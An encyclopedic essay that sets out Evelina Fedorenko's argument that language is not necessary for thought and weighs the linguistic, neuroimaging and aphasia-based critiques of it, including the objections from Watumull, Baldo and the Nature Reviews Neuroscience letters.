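# Critiques of Evelina Fedorenko's claim that language is not needed for thought

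## What Fedorenko claims and how her argument runs

Evelina Fedorenko is a cognitive neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how the brain processes language. She argues that people do not need language to think, and that language is mainly a tool for communication. Philosophers have disputed this question since Plato, who took thought to be the soul's silent conversation with itself. Fedorenko thinks brain science can test it by finding the brain areas that process language, then checking whether they are active while people reason and whether people who have lost the use of them can still reason. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have objected to her idea of what language is, her reading of the brain evidence, and how little that evidence covers.

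Her fullest statement is *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a 2024 article in Nature that she wrote with the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. They define language as the representations and computations with which people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world together with reasoning over that knowledge.

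As an undergraduate, Fedorenko took a class with Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist who regards language as chiefly an instrument of thought. She told The New York Times (2024) that she liked the idea at first but was puzzled by how little evidence he gave for it. Sentences have a hierarchical structure (words combine into phrases, phrases into sentences), and so does much complex thought, so she looked for a brain region that handles such structure, as she explains in the Scientific American interview *You Don’t Need Words to Think*. She found that one set of areas handles the structure of sentences and different areas handle the structure of mathematics and music.

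Fedorenko made a narrower claim in a 2016 review with the aphasia researcher Rosemary Varley, *Language and thought are not the same thing*. They reported that people with almost no remaining language could still add and subtract, solve logic problems and find their way around, and concluded that "many aspects of thought" do not depend on language. In the 2024 article, Fedorenko and her coauthors extended the claim to every form of thought that anyone had tested.

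### Aphasia and the brain networks

Aphasia is the loss of language ability after brain damage, most often a stroke in the left half of the brain. Wilson (2025) explains in *Acquired Language Disorders* that it is a disorder of language itself, not of hearing or of control of the speech muscles. People who use a sign language can develop it too. In global aphasia, a person can barely produce or understand language at all. Researchers who test people with this condition have to explain each task without words, much as they do with infants and animals. They hope to find a dissociation, a case in which one ability is absent or inactive while another works normally.

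Brain imaging offers a second way to look for dissociations, this time in healthy people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of which brain areas are working. Researchers have used it to map the language network, a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when people understand or produce language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) say in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that the temporal part runs nearly the whole length of the lobe. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish this network from Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two areas familiar from textbooks. They hold that those areas deal with planning speech movements and perceiving speech sounds, and that neither is sensitive to meaning.

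The exact position of the language network varies from person to person, so Fedorenko locates it in each volunteer with a language localizer, a scanning task that takes a few minutes. The volunteer reads sentences and strings of nonwords, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences count as that person's language network. The same person can then do a sudoku or a logic puzzle in the scanner while researchers measure activity in those areas. Earlier studies averaged scans across volunteers and reported that language shared areas with arithmetic and reasoning. Fedorenko thinks much of that overlap came from averaging people whose language areas are in slightly different places.

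Hard puzzles raise activity outside the language areas, in the multiple demand network. This set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic and reading computer code. Damage to it makes people worse at solving new problems. Reasoning about what other people believe engages another network, called the theory of mind network. Some of these areas lie close to the language areas, so a single stroke can damage both.

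### The argument, premise by premise

Fedorenko and colleagues do not number their steps, but their case against the necessity of language comes to this:

1. If a form of thought requires language, it must engage language mechanisms, and it must be impossible without them.
2. The language network is where those mechanisms are.
3. The language network is nearly silent (it shows little or no response) in all the non-linguistic thinking tasks that researchers have tested.
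4. Some people with severe aphasia can do such tasks.
5. So language is not necessary for any tested form of thought.

A number puzzle used by The New York Times illustrates the argument. A person sees 123 followed by 321, then sees 456 and has to say or write what comes next. The answer is 654, because the rule is to reverse the digits. If finding this rule required an inner sentence such as "put them in the opposite order", the language network should work harder while people search for the rule, and someone who can no longer build or understand such a sentence should fail. But people with aphasia can solve the puzzle. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with number lists in which a man with severe aphasia even drew a diagram of the reversal rule.

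Two predictions follow from premise 1, and if either fails, the kind of thinking being tested does not require language. The scans test whether that thinking engages language mechanisms, and the patient studies test whether it is possible without them. A critic therefore has to answer both lines of evidence. Both, however, depend on premise 2. If the language network is only part of language, then language may be in use even when the network is quiet, and a person whose network is destroyed may still have some language.

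Fedorenko and colleagues support premise 2 with evidence about how the network behaves. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and it is active both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. They infer that it stores abstract knowledge of language and not just sounds or movements. It responds more strongly to lists of real words than to nonwords, which they read as sensitivity to word meaning, and more strongly still to sentences, which they read as sensitivity to structure. Most theories of linguistic thought rely on words and syntax, so a network that handles both looks like the right place to test those theories. They also suggest, though few linguists of Chomsky's school would accept it, that the network corresponds to the "abstract computational system" that Chomsky, with Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch, placed at the core of language in 2002.

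The tasks behind premise 3 include mathematics, formal logic, working memory, computer code and reasoning about other minds. They also include judgements about the meaning of objects and events, where the qualifier "nearly" matters. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) found that the language network responds when healthy people judge pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. People with global aphasia nonetheless judged the pictures normally. A brain area can evidently take part in a task that a person could do without it, which is one reason why Fedorenko needs evidence from patients as well as brain scans.

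The word "some" is just as important in premise 4, because a single good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that thought is impossible without language. Fedorenko and colleagues cite several patients whose language tests showed severe loss of both words and grammar but who could still do mathematics, reason about causes or work out what someone else believed. Many people with aphasia do badly on reasoning tests, and Wilson notes that other deficits often accompany the language loss. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that this is expected when a stroke damages neighbouring networks together.

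### Two further claims

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that intact language does not guarantee intact thought. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have an intellectual disability while their basic grasp of words and sentence structure is close to typical, and some people with brain damage reason poorly but speak well. Together with the aphasia cases, this makes a double dissociation, meaning that each ability can fail while the other survives.

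Their remaining claim is that the pressures of communication have shaped languages. Frequent words tend to be short, for instance, and grammatically linked words tend to stand close together. One can measure the second tendency by adding up the distances between every pair of linked words in a sentence, counting neighbouring words as one step apart. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", English word order gives a total of 13 and a Japanese-style order gives 15. Two mixed orders, of kinds that are rare in natural languages, give 20 and 22. Across 37 languages, real sentences have lower totals than scrambled versions of them, presumably because long links are hard to produce and understand.

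This evidence supports the word "primarily" in the article's title, but it does not strengthen steps 1 to 5. A system shaped by communication could still be useful for thinking, or even necessary for some of it.

### Which kind of dependence is at issue

Theories that give language a role in thinking differ so much that evidence against one may not count against another. Fedorenko and colleagues sort them along four dimensions. The first is whether language plays a role in all thought (or all thought that something is the case) or only in certain kinds. The second is how important that role is. A necessity claim holds that some form of thought is impossible without language, while a facilitation claim holds only that language makes some thinking faster, easier or more accurate. The third is which kind of linguistic representation is involved. It may be something all languages share, such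 as words and syntax, or a feature of particular languages, such as having a word for a certain concept. The fourth is when language plays its role. A developmental claim holds that people need language to acquire a form of thought, even if adults can then do without it, while other theories give language a continuing role in the adult mind.

Steps 1 to 5 concern whether adults need language for thought. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can make some tasks easier, but add that other symbols may work as well. For example, the numeral "9" represents a group of nine objects as compactly as the word "nine". They are also sceptical that children need language to develop thought, partly because some deaf children who grow up with little access to language still learn to reason in complex ways, but they call the evidence "complex and controversial".

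The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds an intermediate position that shows why the dimensions matter. He thinks the mind consists largely of modules, specialised systems that each use a limited store of information. Some modules form beliefs about one subject, such as the layout of a space or the minds of other people, and pass these beliefs separately to a simple system that decides what to do. In *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, Carruthers proposes that sentences combine the modules' outputs so that a person can draw further inferences from them together. For example, someone who has lost their bearings in a rectangular room might need to find the corner to the left of the blue wall. One module might supply the geometry and another the colour, and a phrase like "left of the blue wall" would combine them.

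Carruthers limits his claim, granting that animals think, that the senses pool their information without language, and that human ancestors could plan before they could talk. He does hold, though, that in adults the sentences are part of the thinking itself, not just a help in learning. Fedorenko and colleagues count the proposal that language combines information across domains among those the aphasia evidence challenges. But the digit puzzle is a poor test of this proposal, because reversing digits may never require two modules to pool their results. Refuting Carruthers would require a patient with aphasia who can draw an inference that clearly needs such pooling.

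### What the article says and what the press said

The qualifications in the Nature article are easy to miss. The heading over the main evidence reads "Language is not necessary for any tested forms of thought", and Fedorenko and her co-authors limit one of their broadest statements to "mature brains". They also write that "it remains possible that future work will uncover some thinking tasks" that engage the language areas and that people with aphasia cannot do, though nobody has found any so far.

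Public coverage left out most of this. The New York Times gave her conclusion as "We don't need language to think", and Scientific American ran a headline saying that people do not need words to think. MIT News' *What is language for?* described language as a tool "for communication, not for thought". Fedorenko contributed to this herself, because although she usually says "so far" in interviews, she also told MIT News that severely affected patients "can do all the things that they could do before their injury", which is true of only some patients on some tasks. More recent publicity has been more careful. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026), an MIT news item on the number-list experiment, says only that logical reasoning does not require language.

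The Nature article also shifts between versions of the claim. In the conclusion, Fedorenko and colleagues call language "unlikely to be a critical substrate for any form of thought", which extends the result to kinds of thinking that nobody has tested. In the abstract, they oppose the view that "we use language for thinking", but people could use language for thinking without needing it. Critics of these sentences have not simply misread her. But some apparent disagreements shrink once the versions are distinguished. The philosopher Guy Dove, whom The New York Times quoted as an opponent, said that people can have thoughts without language and that language "can be an enhancement". The Nature article allows for this claim that language facilitates thought.

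### Where the objections land

Premise 1 does not hold for developmental accounts. If a child needs language to acquire a concept that an adult can then use without language, the concept depends on language, but neither prediction follows.

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition dispute Premise 2. They separate competence (knowledge of a language) from performance (the use of that knowledge on an occasion), and they doubt that a network found by having people read sentences is the whole of language. Watumull (2024) responds directly to Fedorenko from this tradition in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*.

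Critics challenge premise 3 by pointing to inner speech, which is silently talking to oneself, and to verbal interference, in which researchers occupy a person's speech or language with a second task to see whether their thinking suffers. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) challenge premise 4 with clinical evidence in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*. They found that people who had lost mainly grammar often reasoned well, but that none of their patients with severe loss of comprehension did well on a card-sorting test of problem-solving.

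Other critics can accept step 5 but object to any conclusion that goes beyond it. They usually cite abstract concepts such as democracy, because digit puzzles and picture tests provide little evidence about how people think about such concepts.

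## The objection that her brain network is not the whole of language

Premise 2 is that the mechanisms of language are in the language network. Linguists and philosophers in Chomsky's tradition reject it because they think language is a different kind of thing from what Fedorenko measures. Some neuroscientists object instead to the way she maps language in the brain.

### Language as an internal system

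Chomsky sees a language as a system in a person's mind that combines words into structured expressions. In his view, people think with these expressions and only sometimes turn them into speech, writing or signs, so communication is a secondary use. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), Fedorenko calls the language network "a glorified parser", meaning that it works out how the words of a sentence fit together, and says that thinking happens outside it. A follower of Chomsky could accept that description and still argue that thought depends on language. On this view, she has found the machinery that gets sentences in and out of the mind, and the part of language that builds thoughts is somewhere else.

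In *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), Eran Asoulin distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the claim in his title. On the weak reading, people use language mainly to express their thoughts. On the strong reading, which he defends, language gives at least some thoughts their structure. He does not mean that people think in English or Italian, or that all thinking requires language. Without language, birds and insects learn what time of day food appears, estimate how long events last and keep track of where they are. But he sees little evidence that animal thought is productive (able to form endless new thoughts from a limited stock of concepts) or systematic (so that whoever can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog). He thinks the mechanisms underlying all human languages make such thoughts possible.

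Fedorenko can accept the weak reading. The strong reading conflicts with her results only if adults need those mechanisms whenever they think productively and systematically. Asoulin comes close to saying so when he writes that certain perspectives are available to us "only via language". He is claiming that language is necessary for part of human thought, and researchers can test that by studying patients with aphasia. The man with severe aphasia who worked out rules for lists of numbers seems to have been thinking productively and systematically, since he had to combine familiar operations to deal with new lists.

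### Watumull's rejoinder

Watumull goes further than Asoulin and identifies thought with language. Much of his rejoinder is about art, beauty and Plato, but it contains an argument against the Nature article that runs as follows:

1. The article never defines "language" or "thought", so it cannot establish what language is for.
2. Language is a competence (knowledge), but brain scans and tests of patients measure only performance (its use).
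3. Some people cannot read although their language is otherwise normal. Reading is too recent for a separate reading faculty to have evolved, so what these people have lost is one way of using their competence.
4. The same is true of every dissociation in the article, so none of them shows that thought and language are different things.

Step 1 is mistaken, because the article defines both "language" and "thought". Watumull defines them differently. He takes language to be a mathematical function in an individual's mind, built on an operation called Merge that joins two items into a set, so "Cheshire" and "cat" become {Cheshire, cat}. By "thought" he means the process of proposing and criticising ideas, as the philosopher Karl Popper described it, and he takes this to consist of "linguistically-structured argument". By this definition people cannot think without language, but only because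 the definition makes language part of thought. Fedorenko's question also covers other kinds of thinking, such as working out what a friend believes or what caused an accident.

The reading example in step 3 works less well than Watumull supposes. Doctors can tell that a person who cannot read still has language because that person can talk and follow a conversation. Someone with global aphasia does badly at speaking, understanding, reading and writing alike, so there is no such evidence that their competence is intact. Watumull could answer that the patient's reasoning is the evidence, but this assumes that reasoning uses that competence, which is the point in dispute.

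Step 2 has a more general difficulty. Researchers who study aphasia do have to distinguish competence from performance, since a patient who fails to name a picture may still know the word. But if people solve puzzles by using their knowledge of language, then puzzle-solving is a performance too, and it needs some mechanism that can access that knowledge. Watumull therefore has to suppose that aphasia can block every route from competence to words while leaving open a route from competence to reasoning. This is possible, and a patient who could no longer speak or follow instructions, but who reliably sorted grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, would be good evidence of hidden competence. A patient who failed at that as well and still reasoned normally would count against it.

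Watumull does not accept that such tests could settle the matter. He holds that people know from introspection that finding the words for a thought is the same process as creating it, and that "no psychological or neurobiological experiment can falsify" this. Yet he calls introspection "not infallible" when explaining why some people report no inner voice. If people can miss their own inner language when they introspect, they can presumably also mistake the words that accompany a thought for the thought itself.

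His example from Darwin is stronger. He quotes a long passage from *On the Origin of Species*, in which several "if" clauses about variation and the struggle for life lead to the principle of natural selection, and says that no mind without language could think it. The passage proves only that Darwin wrote his argument in words. But it differs from the tasks researchers have given people with aphasia, none of which involves a chain of conditional claims on that scale. Fedorenko's phrase "any tested forms of thought" allows for an exception here.

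### A language that also covers music and mathematics

Scans show that arithmetic barely engages the language network. Watumull can explain this because his notion of language is broad. With the biologist Marc Hauser he has proposed a "Universal Generative Faculty", a set of procedures, with no content of their own, for building structures. The procedures produce sentences from words, music from notes and mathematics from numbers. On this view, someone who does sums while barely using the language network is still using "language" in the broad sense.

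Most people would not call this language. Watumull himself describes the faculty as "effectively a 'language of thought'", and Fedorenko does not dispute that people think in structured mental symbols. She denies that these symbols belong to English or any other natural language. So his conclusion that all thought is linguistic and hers that thought does not need language could both be true.

They could still disagree about the brain. If a single mechanism builds sentences, tunes and equations, some brain area should be active in all three, or some injury should impair all three together. Fedorenko looked for such an area early in her career and found separate ones. Watumull could reply that each domain has its own copy of the procedures. Then the copy that builds sentences may well be in the language network, which is close to premise 2.

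Experiments on the network itself also make it hard to argue that it only handles input and output. Shain, Kean and colleagues, in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (2024), scanned people individually and found that all parts of the network respond to both sentence structure and meaning. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* reports experiments on sentences with their words out of order. When the words had moved only a little, volunteers who saw them one at a time could put them back in a grammatical order, and these strings activated the network as strongly as normal sentences. Strings that volunteers could not repair, such as sentences presented backwards, did not fully engage it. The network therefore tracks structure that people have to work out for themselves, whether they are reading or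 listening.

A Chomskyan can answer that any parser has to consult a grammar, and that the grammar might be stored outside the network. These experiments don't rule that out, but anyone who makes this argument now needs to explain where the second system is and what evidence would reveal it.

### Ambiguity and missing words

Chomsky also argues that if language had developed for communication, it should contain much less ambiguity. Many words and sentences have more than one meaning, which can mislead a listener but does no harm in thinking, because thinkers know which meaning they have in mind.

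Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reply in the Nature article that communication takes less effort with ambiguity, since speakers can reuse short words whenever the context shows which meaning they intend. Suppose a language has 20 consonants and 5 vowels, and its shortest words consist of a consonant, a vowel and a consonant, like "bat". That allows 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 short words. If every word could have only one meaning, the 2,001st meaning would need a longer word. If each short word can have two meanings that rarely come up in the same conversation, the same 2,000 words can express 4,000 meanings. English speakers use "bat" for an animal and for a piece of sports equipment, and hardly anyone misunderstands "the bat flew out of the cave".

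This is a good answer to the claim that ambiguity is a defect. It bears less on Chomsky's internal system, because he treats the sounds of words as part of expressing thoughts, which he considers secondary. He could agree that pressure to communicate has shaped word length and still hold that the system for combining words has a different origin.

Watumull's own argument about design concerns that combining system and relies on missing words rather than ambiguous ones. Merge first builds {Alice, {saw, {which, cat}}}. To form a question, it joins "which cat" from inside this structure to the whole, giving {{which, cat}, {Alice, {saw, {which, cat}}}}. The phrase now occurs twice, but English speakers pronounce only the first copy, as in "Which cat did Alice see?" Listeners have to work out that "which cat" is also the thing seen, which would be easier if speakers pronounced both copies. Watumull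 quotes Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick, who say that language always sacrifices ease of understanding to efficient computation in such cases.

However, dropping a copy also shortens the sentence, and a theory of communication has to include the speaker's effort as well as the listener's. The missing copy is therefore to be expected whether language minimises computation or balances the needs of speaker and listener. To tell these explanations apart, Watumull would need a construction that is easy to compute but worse for speaker and listener taken together.

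### Two letters about the network

The neuroscientific objections appeared as two letters in Nature Reviews Neuroscience. Both respond to the review of the language network that Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published there in 2024, not to the Nature article on language and thought. The review describes the network as strongly interconnected and as selective, meaning that it responds to language but not to other demanding tasks.

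In *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, Murphy and Woolnough (2024) agree with the review that the rear part of the temporal lobe may be the network's most important region. They object that Fedorenko and her co-authors rely too heavily on fMRI to decide what counts as a language area and treat the network as "monolithic". fMRI measures changes in blood flow, which take seconds, while listeners work out the structure of a phrase in a fraction of a second, so different parts of the network could do different jobs in quick succession and look alike on a scan.

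Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply on the same day. That spring, Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, had already argued in *The internal architecture of language* that every part of the network is sensitive to syntax and that the evidence does not support a single "hub" for it. If Murphy and Woolnough are nevertheless right, researchers would have to check each part of the network separately during reasoning tasks, since one small syntactic area might be active while the rest is quiet. They would also have to check whether that area had survived in the patients who reason well. But premise 2 would still hold, because the area would be inside the network.

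Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, make a more radical objection. They call the language localizer circular because researchers define the network as whatever responds more to sentences than to scrambled or noisy language, then test whether those same areas are selective for language. They also think the network is a product of averaging responses across many kinds of words and sentences, and across tens of thousands of voxels, which are small volumes of brain tissue. According to the paper, activity appears all over the brain when researchers look at particular syntactic forms one at a time. They propose instead that the familiar language areas are hubs that coordinate a changing set of other regions.

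Critics who raise this objection ask readers to imagine cutting out Fedorenko's language network, keeping it alive in a vat and feeding it text. They doubt that it would understand anything. Fedorenko could agree, since she thinks the network connects words to meanings stored in other parts of the brain.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. Researchers choose the voxels by their response to sentences, but those voxels could also have responded to a difficult memory task. Fedorenko's group also uses one part of the scan to choose the voxels and another to measure their response to sentences. Other methods find much the same network without a language task. In *Situating the left-lateralized language network* (2020), Braga, DiNicola and colleagues looked for areas whose activity rises and falls together and found a network that closely matched the areas a language task activates.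 *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* (2025) mapped the network in eight people at rest and then showed that it responds to language they can understand. In Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain’s Language Network*, Cory Shain describes finding it in scans of people doing non-linguistic tasks.

One part of the objection still holds. The localizer subtracts the response to nonwords from the response to sentences, so it cannot detect a system that is equally active during both. If Watumull is right that the mind never stops producing language, the system that produces it would also be active while a volunteer reads nonwords, and the subtraction would remove it. Mapping networks in people at rest does not fully solve this, because researchers still identify the language network by checking which one responds to language.

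If language is spread over the whole brain, the imaging half of Fedorenko's argument fails, because low activity in her language network during a logic puzzle would show only that some hubs were less active. The evidence from patients would be less affected, since clinicians diagnose severe aphasia from what a person can no longer say or understand, wherever in the brain those abilities reside. Even if language is spread this widely, thinking might not require it, because areas that process both sentences and other things might be doing something that is not linguistic.

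In a third letter on the review, Yannick Becker and Angela Friederici accept that there is a core language network but disagree with Fedorenko about its boundaries. According to MPI CBS's *Core language network separated from other networks during primate evolution* (2024), they argue that the network became separate from others during primate evolution. They include BA44, part of the traditional Broca's area, in the network, whereas Fedorenko treats Broca's area as a region for planning speech.

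### Language areas outside the core

Fedorenko's group has since looked for language areas in the rest of the brain. She told Trafton (2026), in *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought*, that she had tried to include them in her first papers but met "a huge amount of resistance" from colleagues who were sure these areas had nothing to do with language.

In *The Extended Language Network* (2026), Wolna, Wright and colleagues analysed scans of 772 people who had done the language localizer. Of these, 86 had also listened to clear and unintelligible recordings of stories, and 489 had done a hard memory task with squares flashing on a grid. The researchers counted an area as responsive if it reacted to both written and spoken language, and as selective if it also reacted more to language than to the memory task. Outside the core areas on the left and their counterparts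 on the right, they found 17 responsive areas, 14 of them selective. They include areas at the tips of the temporal lobes, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and in the cerebellum at the back of the brain.

These areas are widely scattered but small. The language-responsive tissue in the cortex and cerebellum averaged 22.1 cubic centimetres, with large differences between people. The core areas on the left made up 15.2 of this and their counterparts on the right 3.6, which leaves about 3.3 for the newly identified areas. The paper puts the total at roughly 3.5% of the brain's grey matter, but dividing it by the paper's average grey-matter volume of 942 cubic centimetres gives about 2.3%. Trafton's article for MIT News says that the 17 new areas alone make up about 5% of the whole brain, which is not what the study found.

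Wolna and colleagues cite the result as evidence against the idea that the entire brain processes language. They also failed to confirm some earlier reports of language processing in unexpected places. Parts of the visual cortex and the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) responded differently to reading and listening. They argue that a region is not a language area just because language can activate it. A horror story can engage the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, but so can a frightening picture.

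That example also shows a weakness in their own test, which classed parts of the amygdala as language-selective. A task about flashing squares has no emotional content, so it cannot show whether the amygdala responds to the sentences or to what they describe. The researchers acknowledge that some of their areas may also respond to music, gestures or meanings that do not involve words.

This matters for premise 3 as well as premise 2. The evidence that language areas show little activity during mathematics, logic and other reasoning comes from the core network, and the memory task is the only non-linguistic task in the new study. If one of the outlying areas turned out to be both essential for language and active during reasoning, Fedorenko would have to rely on evidence from patients to show that people can reason without that area.

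## Whether adults use language to think: aphasia, brain scans and inner speech

Premise 3 is that the language network barely responds while adults do non-linguistic thinking, and premise 4 is that some people with severe aphasia can still do such thinking. The best recent evidence for both comes from Fedorenko's own laboratory. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned 29 healthy adults while they solved logic problems, and gave similar problems to two men with severe aphasia.

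### Logic problems in the scanner

In one task, volunteers had to discover a rule. They saw one list of digits change into another, guessed the rule, and typed what it would do to a new list. The rule might be to add 2 to every number, or to remove repeats, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 3, 5. After eight of these problems, the researchers revealed the rule in a diagram and the volunteers applied it to two more lists. Comparing brain activity before and after the diagram appeared separates finding a rule from using it.

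Another task used syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two statements. If told that the cat is awake whenever the lamp is on, most people see at once that if the lamp is on now, the cat must be awake. They find it harder to see that if the cat is asleep, the lamp must be off. Kean and colleagues compared brain activity during the harder and easier arguments. In a matrix task, volunteers picked which of four geometric patterns did not belong. They could solve the easy sets at a glance but had to work out a rule for the hard ones.

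The table gives the language network's average response in each condition, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. The top row, from the language localizer, shows how strongly the network responds to language itself.

| Comparison | Control condition | Test condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against nonwords | 0.74 | 2.29 | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule against applying it | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
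| Hard against easy syllogisms | 1.94 | 1.89 | −0.04 |
| Hard against easy patterns | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

Finding a rule raised the network's activity by about a sixth as much as reading sentences did. The rise is statistically reliable (p = 0.02), so the claim in the paper's abstract that the network "is not engaged" in logical reasoning is slightly too strong. Even so, the network responded less while people searched for a rule than while they read meaningless nonwords. If they had been composing inner sentences about the numbers, the network would probably have been much more active.

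The syllogism result is easier to misread because the −0.04 measures only the effect of difficulty. The language network responded strongly to both easy and hard arguments, since volunteers had to read both. Kean and colleagues think the network parses the sentences and passes the result to a separate system that does the deduction. If harder deductions required more inner sentences, activity should have risen, and it did not. But the language network could still carry out a reasoning step that easy and hard arguments share, and this comparison would not detect it.

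The harder problems did increase activity elsewhere in the brain, in the multiple demand network when people searched for rules or solved matrices, and in a different set of frontal and parietal areas when they judged syllogisms. Kean and colleagues also allow that people might use language too briefly for fMRI to detect, and that electrodes inside the skull might then pick it up.

### Two men with severe aphasia

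The two patients, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. They scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They could not reliably tell who had splashed whom in a sentence about a diver splashing a dolphin. Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, similar to the scores of 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard matrix test, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

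One such patient is enough to refute the claim that these tasks require grammar. Kean and colleagues add that milder cases would be weaker evidence, because those patients might be reasoning with the language they still have.

Two patients cannot show how often reasoning survives severe aphasia or how healthy people normally reason. S.A. had lived with aphasia for some thirty years and may have developed ways of solving problems that other people never need. Such methods would still contradict the claim that reasoning requires language. But because other people may not use them, Fedorenko needs the brain scans to show what people with intact language do.

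The choice of tasks also limits what the result shows. The syllogisms were in words, so the patients could not attempt them, and the matrix test mixes deduction with guessing at rules, so the men's results give no evidence about deduction alone. Digits and shapes are very different from everyday reasoning, such as working out why a friend has stopped calling, and Kean and colleagues want tests set in more realistic contexts.

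### Patients who reason badly

Larger studies of aphasia are less encouraging for Fedorenko's claim. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo and colleagues used a test in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and changes the rule without warning, so the person has to work out each new rule. The researchers compared 46 people with aphasia and 35 without it, all of whom had had a stroke in the left hemisphere. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 possible sorts, and the others 4.4. Of the language skills measured, only comprehension predicted the score. None of the seven people in the groups with the worst comprehension completed more than one sort.

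Baldo and colleagues also asked 37 people with aphasia and 23 without it to arrange pictures into a story. The group with aphasia scored 35% and the other group 61%. On a task that needs less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing, the scores were 49% and 69%. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area, they found a significant difference between the groups only on the story task. They conclude that aphasia is associated with a particular weakness in reasoning.

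The picture tests support that conclusion only weakly. The two gaps, of 26 and 20 points, are similar, and the paper reports no direct test of whether they differ. By the tests' own norms, slightly more of the people with aphasia were impaired at finding the missing part (19%) than at arranging the story (14%). Their damaged areas were also about four times as large on average as those of stroke patients without aphasia, so the adjustment for size has to account for a large difference. One person with Wernicke's aphasia, which severely affects comprehension, scored 70% on the story task. Baldo and colleagues describe this as moderately impaired, but it is higher than the average for stroke patients without aphasia.

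Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, cite work by Koemeda-Lutz and colleagues (1987) in which people with aphasia had trouble seeing, for example, that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Seeing this requires ignoring everything else about the two objects, such as shape and size, just as sorting cards by colour requires ignoring the shapes. The word "red" might help people focus on the one relevant feature, which would explain why people who have lost words find both tasks hard.

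### What nearby damage can explain

In the 2026 paper, Fedorenko and her coauthors repeat their reply that strokes often damage neighbouring networks together, and add that a dissociation is therefore more informative than a correlation. This is a good reason not to conclude from Baldo's results that language is necessary for reasoning, but Baldo and colleagues do not conclude that. They say that language supports higher-level reasoning but is not essential to it, and they accept that separate but overlapping networks might explain their data. The disagreement is over whether language helps reasoning, and the reply explains less of the evidence for that claim. Fedorenko and her coauthors do not identify the neighbouring area that these patients had lost, or explain why comprehension predicted card sorting when fluency and naming did not. Adjusting for the size of the damage does not settle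 the question either, because a small injury in one place can do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

In earlier work, Baldo's group linked failures on matrix problems that required reasoning about relations to damage in the rear of the left temporal lobe, which is important for language. The multiple demand network lies elsewhere, so damage to it is not the obvious explanation. But S.A. and G.S. did very well on matrices despite large lesions that included the left temporal lobe. Perhaps language usually helps with such problems but other methods can replace it. Or perhaps the rear temporal lobe contains tissue that serves reasoning and not language, and these two men kept it. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure how much of each network every patient has lost and see whether comprehension still predicts reasoning.

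The two sides also disagree about what counts as severe aphasia. Baldo and colleagues reserve the term for people who cannot say anything meaningful and often cannot match a single word to a picture. They argue that the well-known patients who reason normally had mostly lost grammar and still understood many words. Fedorenko and colleagues say that the patients they cite had severe difficulties with both grammar and words. Kean and colleagues emphasise S.A.'s and G.S.'s scores on sentences, so a critic could still suppose that single words helped these men to think. A patient who cannot match words to pictures but still does well at card sorting would best answer that objection.

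### How common inner speech is, and what it does

Baldo and colleagues suspect that inner speech connects language with reasoning. People who can no longer form meaningful sentences aloud probably cannot form them silently either, and so cannot talk themselves through a problem. Patients who understand language but struggle to speak may still have an inner voice, which would explain why many of them reason fairly well.

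Inner speech is common but far from constant. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* (Alexander, Hedrick and Stark, 2024) describes a study in which young adults carried a beeper and noted what was in their minds just before it sounded. They reported inner speech in 26% of these moments on average, but individuals ranged from 0 to 75%. Questionnaires tend to give higher figures, perhaps because people who answer from memory overestimate how often they talk to themselves.

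The best evidence that inner speech has a function comes from research on short-term memory. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes the standard model, in which a memory of spoken sounds fades within a second or two unless the person silently repeats them. Accordingly, people remember fewer words from a list if the words take longer to say, and they confuse words that sound alike. Someone who keeps a phone number or a rule in mind this way is using language to support thinking. But the thinking itself need not consist of sentences, so Fedorenko can accept the finding as a case of language facilitating thought.

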